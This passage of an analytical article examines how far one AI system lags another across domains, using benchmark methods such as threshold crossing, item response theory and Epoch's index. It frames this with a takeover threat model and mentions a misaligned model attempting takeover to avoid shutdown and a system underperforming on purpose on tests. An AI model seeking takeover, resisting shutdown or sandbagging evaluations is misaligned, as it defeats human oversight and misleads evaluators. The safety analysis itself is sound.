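# How far behind is one AI system? Measuring capability lag domain by domain

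## What does it mean for one AI system to be behind another?

Capability lag is the amount of time by which one AI system's abilities trail another's. Researchers estimate it by giving both systems the same benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and working out how long ago the stronger one first did as well as the weaker one does now. People usually report the lag as one number, saying that a company, a country or a freely downloadable model is "six months behind". That number covers many abilities, and the lag may differ between them. A system that trails by three months at breaking into computer networks may trail by a year at persuading people, or even lead.

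The unevenness is a nuisance for someone choosing a chatbot, but it could matter much more in a scenario that worries AI safety researchers. In this scenario, the most capable AI system in the world is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with what people want, and it would take control to achieve them. A weaker, aligned system, which does what the people it works for intend, has to help stop it. How far behind can the weaker system be before the defence fails?

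The misaligned system is the attacker in this scenario, and the defender is the aligned AI together with the people and institutions it works for. Including the people and institutions matters because, as Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a system can beat the best individual human workers by a wide margin and still lose to the best human organisations equipped with the best available technology, including aligned AI. An attacker that is very good at hacking would also face the cyber defences of its own time, which may be much better than today's.

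Byrnes (2022) is more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He expects good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems about as broadly able as people) to fail as protectors in many scenarios, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and resources may run short. If he is right, even a defender with no lag could fall short in some areas and would need a lead.

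The attacker may also not be stronger. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that early misaligned systems may be roughly a match for humanity or weaker. A model that expects its developer to shut it down might attempt a takeover despite poor odds, since waiting means certain defeat. A stronger attacker is still the harder case, and the size of the lag matters most there.

### What the defender has to prevent

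A defender can recover from losing a bank's customer records, or even a whole bank, but not from an opponent's decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses that term for technological and other advantages large enough for complete domination of the world. The threshold changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

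*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises how Bostrom connects this advantage to lag. In past technological races, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI progress accelerates sharply, a project that starts just behind the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. In a dissent included with the summary, Paul Christiano replies that new technologies normally spread before a small group can exploit them alone. He thought it conceivable but unlikely that a team with a billion-dollar budget could achieve the roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity it would need to outcompete the rest of the world.

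Christiano's objection is strongest when applied to a small project that doesn't share its technology. It seems weaker when applied to a system that already runs across much of the economy, although Grace adds that copies of one AI working for different owners need not act as a single party.

### Points and months

Describing lag more exactly requires splitting ability into domains, which are groups of related tasks used to compare systems, such as cyber operations or persuasion. A system's capability profile is its set of scores, one for each domain. The table below gives invented profiles for two systems on 1 October, with scores out of 100.

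| Domain | Leader's score | Follower's score | Level gap | When the leader first had the follower's present score | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 80 | 60 | 20 points | 1 June this year | 4 months |
| Persuasion | 70 | 65 | 5 points | 1 October last year | 12 months |
| Science | 90 | 60 | 30 points | 1 April this year | 6 months |

The level gap is the difference between the two scores at the same moment. The time lag in a domain *d* is

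$$L_d = t - t_d^{*}$$

where *t* is today's date and $t_d^{*}$ is the date on which the leader first reached the follower's present score in *d*. The list of time lags, here 4, 12 and 6 months, is the lag profile of the pair. Since a released model has no long history of its own, "the leader" in this formula has to mean one developer's successive models, or else the frontier: the best score that any system had reached by each date.

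The persuasion row shows the follower closest to the leader in points but furthest behind in months, because the leader took a year to gain its last five points there. In cyber operations and science, the leader gained five points a month.

Subtracting one score from another only makes sense when both are on the same scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as the capability of AI minus society's capacity to control it, but warns that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. Subtracting a defender's score at repairing software from an attacker's score at breaking it has the same problem. If two systems take the same test, their scores can be subtracted, but the difference only shows how they compare on that test.

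It is not obvious whether a lead in points or a lead in months decides a conflict, and Kokotajlo publicly changed his mind about it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) began with time. He adopted Christiano's suggestion that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He reasoned that if a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be decisive in the AI era.

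Kokotajlo used chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means roughly a 90% chance of winning, to express how much advantage 30 years of progress had given. He estimated that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of three decades earlier. Germany in 1939 would probably have had that advantage over everyone in 1910. These ratings are historical intuitions expressed as numbers, and Kokotajlo says that he is no historian. His naval examples give the intuitions some support. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

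Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument, which he explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in secret ideas, which is a kind of level gap, with a lead in clock time. In his analogy, two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows all the way up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents research that everyone can read. So when progress speeds up everywhere, a leader who contributes only a small part of it will struggle to stay years ahead.

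If the leader gains *v* points a month, then over short periods a lag of *L* months is a level gap of about *v* × *L* points. A six-month lag is a gap of six points if the leader gains one point a month, and sixty if it gains ten. A reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky".

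The reader's version seems more natural for a direct contest, because each side competes with the abilities it has that day. A lag in months is useful for other things, such as estimating how long the follower would need to catch up if it repeated the leader's path at the leader's pace.

### Dominance and crossing profiles

In the invented table, the leader scores higher in all three domains. One system dominates another when it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. No weighting of the domains can then put the follower ahead, but the size of its lag depends on the weights. Someone who cares only about cyber operations will say the follower is 4 months behind, and someone who cares only about persuasion will say 12 months. Equal weights give a little over 7 months, which is not the lag in any of the three domains.

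Two systems' capability profiles cross when each system leads in at least one domain. In a domain where the supposed follower leads, the formula for time lag has no solution, because the supposed leader has never reached the follower's score. To measure the lag in that domain, one has to swap the roles and count the result as negative. Whether the supposed follower is behind overall then depends on how much weight each domain gets.

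OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, two leading models of 2026, are each ahead of the other on a different benchmark. Astra leads on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. It scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), while Opus 5 scored 30.16% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Opus 5 leads on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. With tools, it scored 63.6% and Astra scored 57.2%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

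In a weighted average of the raw percentages on these two tests, Astra would come out ahead unless the exam carried more than about 84% of the weight. Astra also leads in 18 of the 22 rows of capability results in OpenAI's table where both models have scores. Some of those leads are large, such as 88.0% to 12.5% on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out the logic of a program without its source code. But OpenAI chose the rows, and one of the four that Opus 5 leads is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, where it scores 63.1 to Astra's 61.2. Buyers will disagree about which model is behind depending on whether they count rows or trust the composite.

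Even on a single test, which system is behind can depend on the set-up. A harness is the software that passes tasks to a model and manages what it remembers between steps. Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every provider alike. Astra reached 99.9% on a second harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. The 62.7% also comes from Astra's "max" reasoning effort setting, whereas ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at "high", where Astra scored 54.8% on the Standard harness.

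Astra leads on any of these readings, but whether its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, leads Opus 5 may depend on the test settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discards the model's reasoning after each action, and OpenAI claimed that Sol overtook Opus 5 under OpenAI's own settings, which preserve that reasoning.

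### Jagged against people, uneven against each other

People usually call an AI system with striking strengths and odd weaknesses "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues of people doing knowledge work with AI. In that study, the line between tasks AI could and could not automate did not match how difficult the tasks seemed to people.

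Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also compare models with people. They take a model's score on a task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the human baseline on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. A system that was equally far above people at everything, or equally far below, would count as smooth. They also propose a jaggedness index, a single number for how much a system's relative scores vary across tasks.

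How unevenly one AI system lags another across domains is a different quantity from how jagged either system is by human standards. Suppose the follower matches, in every domain, what the leader could do six months ago. The lag is then six months everywhere, even if both systems are superb at mathematics and poor at visual puzzles. The lag can also vary when neither system is jagged. Suppose that in every domain the leader stands two standard deviations above the human average and the follower stands one above. If the leader took three months to go from one to two in persuasion and twelve months in science, the follower is three months behind in persuasion and a year behind in science.

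Jaggedness relative to people does matter for the defender, because Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged system may depend on humans to bridge the gaps in its abilities. An aligned AI has people willing to help it, so falling below human level in a domain may weaken the defence only a little, provided that people can do the work fast enough. A misaligned system would presumably have to hire or deceive people to get the same help.

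### Who is ahead in the published figures

Most published lags compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which their developers control. In these comparisons, defenders usually have the stronger system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber operations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this lag as time for organisations with access to the best closed systems to strengthen their networks before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

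If the leading system were misaligned, the attacker would be ahead instead of the defender. The attacker would already have had, for the same 4 to 7 months, abilities that the defender was only now acquiring, and the defender would get no such window. Applying the figure to a superintelligent attacker also assumes that the leader still improves at about the pace of today's laboratories. If it improves ten times faster, a lag of the same few months means a gap in capability level about ten times as wide.

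## How are test scores turned into months behind?

Turning a gap in scores into a lag requires the date when the leader first reached the follower's score. News reports often leave that date out. For example, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison on the LiveBench benchmark, where a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and one from Anthropic scored 83.4. The 3% is the difference in scores, while the lag depends on when Anthropic first passed 81.1.

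Researchers mostly estimate how many months behind a model is in one of three ways. They look up when an earlier model reached the same score on the same test, fit a statistical model to the results on individual tasks, or combine average scores from many benchmarks into an index. These methods can give estimates that differ by several months for the same model.

### Threshold crossing

The simplest method is to choose a benchmark score and measure the time from when the first closed model reaches it to when the first open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several such scores when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

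An analysis from 2026 did this on 17 benchmarks and obtained about 110 measurements. On most benchmarks, the analysts set a threshold at every five percentage points. If the same two models were first past several thresholds on one benchmark, the analysts counted the pair once. They also excluded a measurement if a major model that was never tested on the benchmark would probably have crossed the threshold sooner. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of these judgements. The analysts overruled it in some cases, always to include more measurements.

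A gap that opened in September 2024 and closed in January 2025 could be charted at either date. The forward-looking version charts it at September and suits someone who wants to know how long open models will take to reach what closed models can do now. Nobody can measure that yet for today's best closed models, because open models haven't matched them. Leaving out these unmatched models would make the recent gap look too small, since only the gaps that closed quickly would be in the data. The analysts therefore used the backward-looking version, which charts the 4.3-month gap at January and measures how old a gap was when an open model closed it.

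The backward-looking version can exaggerate the lag of a model that improves in one big jump. Suppose the best open model scores 30% and its successor scores 50%. The successor is the first open model to reach 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, so a lag is recorded at each of those scores. If closed models passed 35% a year ago and 50% four months ago, the data include lags of twelve and four months. Only the four-month lag matches $L_d$, which compares the follower's present score with the leader's history. A reader of the analysis asked how Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could be ten months behind on one benchmark. The analysts replied that the model itself was less than ten months behind, but had closed a gap that was about ten months old.

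Chance also distorts the date from which the lag is counted. Scores vary from run to run, so the first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that scored a little high by luck, an effect called the winner's curse. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early by luck, which makes the gap look longer.

The method can produce very different lags for the same period because it measures each benchmark separately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, of a lag of about 5 to 22 months depending on the task. One way to get a single figure is to measure the lag on a composite score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, and found the same 130 days for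 R1.

Raschka's newest figures show why a lag needs a date. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score that much earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although its score had not changed. A model that doesn't improve falls another day behind every day, so a lag averaged over several months will usually be longer than the lag on release day.

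Analysts who use threshold crossing disagree on whether the gap is growing. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. The two analyses use different tests, but some of the disagreement probably comes from where the trend starts. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart, but a trend will tend to point down if it starts from V3's ten months and up if it starts from R1's four.

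### Item response theory

A benchmark average hides which tasks a model solved. Item response theory, which comes from the study of exams, uses the individual answers. From a table of which student got which question right, it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is, both at once. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, CAISI (2026) used the formula

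$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model *i* solves task *j*, $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its capability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Capability is latent, meaning it can't be observed directly, so CAISI estimates it by finding the values of $\theta$ and $\delta$ that best fit the whole table of results, which covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

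The benchmarks fall into five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weights the domains equally, and weights the benchmarks within each domain equally. If a domain has only one benchmark, that benchmark therefore counts as much as all the benchmarks in a three-benchmark domain combined.

CAISI publishes the capabilities on a stretched scale that resembles chess ratings. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 points on the scale mean a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the leading model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 1260. The ratio of their odds is

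$$10^{(1260-800)/400} = 10^{1.15} \approx 14$$

If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds of success are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. Dividing by 14 gives DeepSeek odds of about 0.28, or a probability of 0.28 / 1.28, which is 22%. On easier or harder tasks, the same 460 points can produce a quite different gap in success rates.

| Leader's success rate on a task | Follower's success rate, 460 points below |
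|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 99% | 88% |

This arithmetic applies to single tasks, but a whole benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with hard ones that neither solves, so benchmark averages are usually closer together than the table implies. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%. For a single task that GPT-5.5 solves 79% of the time, the formula would give DeepSeek about 21%. DeepSeek may also be better at these puzzles than its overall score suggests.

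CAISI converts test scores into months by plotting capability against release date and fitting one straight line to US frontier models and another to Chinese ones. A US frontier model is one that scored higher than every earlier US model. The horizontal gap between the lines is the lag, which CAISI puts at roughly 8 months. Comparing individual models gives the same result, since DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out about 8 months earlier.

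CAISI reports a margin of error of ±28 points for both models. If GPT-5 also scores near 800, the frontier gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. At that rate, 28 points is only about half a month of progress, so random error in the scores is a small part of the uncertainty. The assumptions behind the scale and the choice of tests could easily matter more.

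One of those assumptions is that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested this on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them, finding that the sharpness of the questions varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Those benchmarks measure whether a model responds safely rather than how able it is, so CAISI's tests may behave better. CAISI chose the simpler version because it is simple and predicts results well. The usual repair is to multiply the difference between capability and difficulty by a number $a_j$ for each task, called its discrimination:

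$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - \delta_j)\big)$$

Even with this repair, a model with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance of success on every task. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that real models differ systematically in which tasks suit them. LSIRM places models and tasks on a map and lets the distance between them affect the chance of success. Neither version of CAISI's formula includes this distance, so neither can represent two systems that each do better than the other on some tasks.

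### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory requires the result of every task, but developers often publish only averages. Benchmarks also stay useful for only one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate, before leading models solve nearly all of their tasks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by stitching benchmarks together. If many models have taken both an old test and a newer one, their scores show how much harder the newer one is, and the index can then place a model that took only one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the original version from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is close to the one above, but it predicts the average score of model *m* on benchmark *b* instead of the result of a single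 task:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, an earlier set of visual puzzles. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. This 13-percentage-point gap comes from the difference in slope, since the model's ability is the same in both cases. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

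The slope also determines how many months a given gap in percentage points represents. The frontier has risen by about 14 to 15 ECI points a year since 2024. Near the middle of the scale, a gap of ten percentage points on WeirdML equals about five ECI points, or about four months of progress. The same gap on ARC-AGI equals about two ECI points, or less than two months.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *FAQ* warns that a single score is meaningless by itself, although differences between models are meaningful, and that a model's score may shift when new results for other models are added. A published lag could therefore change without anyone retesting either system.

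CAISI decides how much each domain counts, whereas the weights in the ECI depend partly on which benchmarks exist. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. A domain with few public tests, such as persuasion, would hardly affect such an index.

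### How an 8-point gap became a 4-month lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 8 ECI points and four months. At 14 to 15 points a year, 8 points should take 6 to 7 months. Epoch also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from what Epoch means by catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly redrew its set of benchmark scores many times, repeating some scores and leaving out others, and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older frontier model if the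 open model scored higher in at least 5% of these redraws. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the frontier model's, the average lag grew from four months to six.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.60 in Epoch's table. That is a little below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 153.72, but Kimi's plausible range runs from 148 to 159. If Kimi beat GPT-5.2 in 10% of the redraws and almost never beat the stronger models released on 5 February, Epoch's rule would put it about two and a half months behind on its release day. The strict rule puts it five months behind, because the first frontier model to score higher than Kimi was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November.

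The 5% rule favors the follower, and more so when the data are worse. An open model with few or erratic results has a wide plausible range, so it will beat more of the old frontier models in one redraw out of twenty and look less far behind. A defender that needed to be confident it had caught up would want to come out ahead in, say, 95% of the redraws, which would make the lag longer than six months.

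The strict rule still depends on a convention, because no leading model had exactly Kimi's score of 151.60. The top score in Epoch's table jumped from 150.00 with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to 153.45 with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. On its release day, Kimi was five months behind if we count from Gemini 3 Pro, and more than eight if we count from GPT-5, the last frontier model it beats. A straight line between the two models' scores reaches 151.60 in late September, which gives a lag of about seven months. All three methods are reasonable, and the choice matters more when the top score rises in large, rare jumps.

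Even the 8 points are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 7 to 11, which could mean under six months to over nine at the usual pace. Epoch previously estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a later figure from an Epoch report, which put the open-weight GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That would be a marked widening if Epoch measured it the same way, but comparing one pair of models may not be equivalent to taking an average over five months.

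### Which tests, and who has seen them

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag more than the choice of method. In the 17-benchmark analysis, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are not freely available.

Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro are similarly split. It looked about as capable as models released 2 months earlier on the tests in DeepSeek's own report, but 8 months behind on CAISI's. yaroslavvb estimated a lag of 2.2 months using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But its suite includes both public and private tests, and the difference between 2 and 8 months reflects who chose the tests as well as who had seen them.

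The private gap most likely exists because developers of open models train harder for public tests. Some may accidentally include test questions in the training data, and others may choose training material that resembles the tests. Epoch AI cites the second practice as a reason its own estimate may be too low. If developers of closed models also learn more from their customers' everyday work, the gap in real use could be larger than on any benchmark, though this is speculation.

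Other errors can instead make the private gap too long. People who run private tests often rent open models from outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. On a few private benchmarks, developers of closed models had some access to the questions, which could have raised their models' scores. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware it controlled and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

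The measured gap also depends on how a test is marked and which tests an index includes. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored models on a security benchmark with several stages. On one stage, the median open-weight model led the median closed one by 0.63 to 0.43 under the original marking but trailed it by 0.63 to 0.70 under the new marking. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in late 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests, which include a measure of how often a model makes things up.

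### Harnesses and budgets

A model's test score also depends on its budget and on the software that runs it during the test, called the harness. A change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. On the Standard harness, Astra's score also depended heavily on reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does before it acts, and ranged from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max". On the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, ARC Prize measured scores between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including no reasoning effort.

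If an open-weight model scores 80% on ARC-AGI-3 next year, whether it is behind Astra will depend on which harness Astra's score comes from. Astra never reached 80% on the Standard harness, so the open model would be ahead, but Astra passed 80% at launch on the Provider Adapter, which would put the open model months behind. Scores from the two harnesses are easy to mix up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness.

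In a real conflict, each side would presumably use its best set-up, so scores from each system's own best harness seem more relevant there than scores from a shared one, even though they make the comparison less tidy.

The measured lag may also depend on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, testers let a model read and write. CAISI allows 1 million on some tests and 500,000 on another, with each token the model reads counting as less than one. AISI allowed 2.5 million per attempt on its shorter cyber tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million on a larger set of tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones, so on those tasks, at least, the lag did not depend on the limit.

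The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts on different models. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A comparison at equal cost would have given DeepSeek about 70 times as many tokens. That could shorten its lag on tasks where a model keeps making progress for as long as it runs, but it would not help on tasks where the model gets stuck.

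Testers also have to get each model to perform as well as it can. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up for them. CAISI tested some closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The lag behind the versions ordinary customers use may therefore be shorter than CAISI's figures suggest.

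### Ceilings and floors

Mathematics counts for a fifth of CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but all four models compared scored near the ceiling on its three mathematics tests, between 90% and 100%. On one, a set of 55 competition problems, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96%. If the problems were equally hard, a 14-fold advantage in the odds of solving each one would have put GPT-5.5 at 99.7%, or about two more problems solved.

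Small faults in testing can easily outweigh a difference of that size. Some benchmarks have wrong answers in their answer keys, so even a perfect model would score below 100%, as Ho and colleagues note. For the mathematics tests in its later assessment, CAISI used a prompt that GLM-5.2's developer recommended, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The leader can't show its full advantage on tests where both systems score near the maximum, so these tests probably bring the two systems' overall scores closer together and shorten the estimated lag.

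yaroslavvb's index has the same problem at the low end. It consists of hard modern tests on which models from 2023 all score low, so their order is partly chance. The index ranked a small model called Solar Mini above clearly stronger open models of the time, and yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini by hand. To guard against the problem at both ends, Epoch includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90% in its index.

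When a follower is far behind, test ceilings make it hard to measure both its time lag and its level gap with the same test. If the follower scores 40% on a test where the leader reached the ceiling two years ago, the time lag is easy to find from the date when the leader scored 40%. The level gap is hard to measure because the leader's score stopped rising at the ceiling. A newer, harder test can measure the level gap, but it may have no record of when the leader was at the follower's level unless someone runs the leader's old models on it.

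### Models nobody outside has tested

All of these methods date a capability from a public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch gives this as another reason its estimate of the lag may be too short. For example, Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and without an ECI. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, outsiders will date every threshold it crosses three months too late.

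This matters more for the attacker than for the closed models in today's comparisons. A misaligned system could act from inside the laboratory that built it before any outsider had tested it. A system may also underperform on purpose, and its scores would then understate its lead even if they were carefully converted into months.

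## Is a system equally far behind in cyber and overall?

The cleanest comparison of cyber and overall lag comes from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and a little over four months behind in cyber.

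The same testers made both estimates with the same method, so differences between laboratories can't explain the result. But two months is about the smallest gap this kind of comparison can show. If testers describe a model by naming the frontier release it most resembles, its two lags will either be identical or differ by at least the time between releases, and GLM-5.2's lags are one release apart. In Epoch AI's list of models that set a new overall record, GPT-5.2 Pro appears on 11 December and the next entry, GPT-5.3 Codex, on 5 February, the day Opus 4.6 also came out.

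Cyber also counts towards CAISI's overall score, so the other domains taken together are probably more than six months behind. GLM-5.2 seems weakest in software engineering. It scored 42% on PortBench, a test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

PortBench is also the only one of the nine capability tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment that CAISI describes as non-public. Both cyber tests are public, and open models tend to do better on public tests. GLM-5.2 may therefore look stronger in cyber partly because CAISI didn't include a private cyber test. AISI's results count somewhat against this explanation, because AISI used its own suite of cyber tasks and also found a four-month lag.

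### Single tasks and a whole network

AISI's suite has 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as working out what a program does or finding a weakness in a website. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and only eight require an expert with ten or more years' experience. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest cyber models from four months earlier.

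AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

AISI found cyber lags of four months and nearly seven months for the same model. These differ by more than CAISI's cyber and overall figures do. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, although results on its other networks were broadly similar.

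Nobody knows why GLM-5.2 stalled. AISI notes that the model may have lacked the skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a long plan going. A third possibility is that small weaknesses added up. Suppose one model gets through each step 98% of the time and another 95%. They would be hard to tell apart on 70 separate tasks, but the first would complete 32 steps in a row about 52% of the time and the second about 19%. GLM-5.2 could therefore be slightly worse than Opus 4.6 at everything without the difference showing up on AISI's narrow tasks. But GLM-5.2 stalled at about the same place as an older model, which suggests a single obstacle, since small errors should stop different attempts at different steps.

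DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar pattern. It matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on AISI's narrow tasks, but on the network it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model even when it was new, so the frontier must have passed DeepSeek's level there at least seven months before DeepSeek's release, and perhaps well before that.

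Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro is further behind in cyber than overall depends on which overall figure one uses. Its five-month lag in narrow cyber skills is longer than the two-month overall lag implied by the tests DeepSeek chose, but shorter than CAISI's estimate of eight months. CAISI's figure seems more trustworthy, and it would mean the model is less far behind in narrow cyber skills than overall. But CAISI gives no separate cyber lag to confirm this. The only cyber result it lists is 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, and it estimated that score statistically after running only some of them.

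### Partial success and full success

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, shows how much the size of a cyber gap can depend on what counts as success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives scores but no lag in months, and it covers only cyber.

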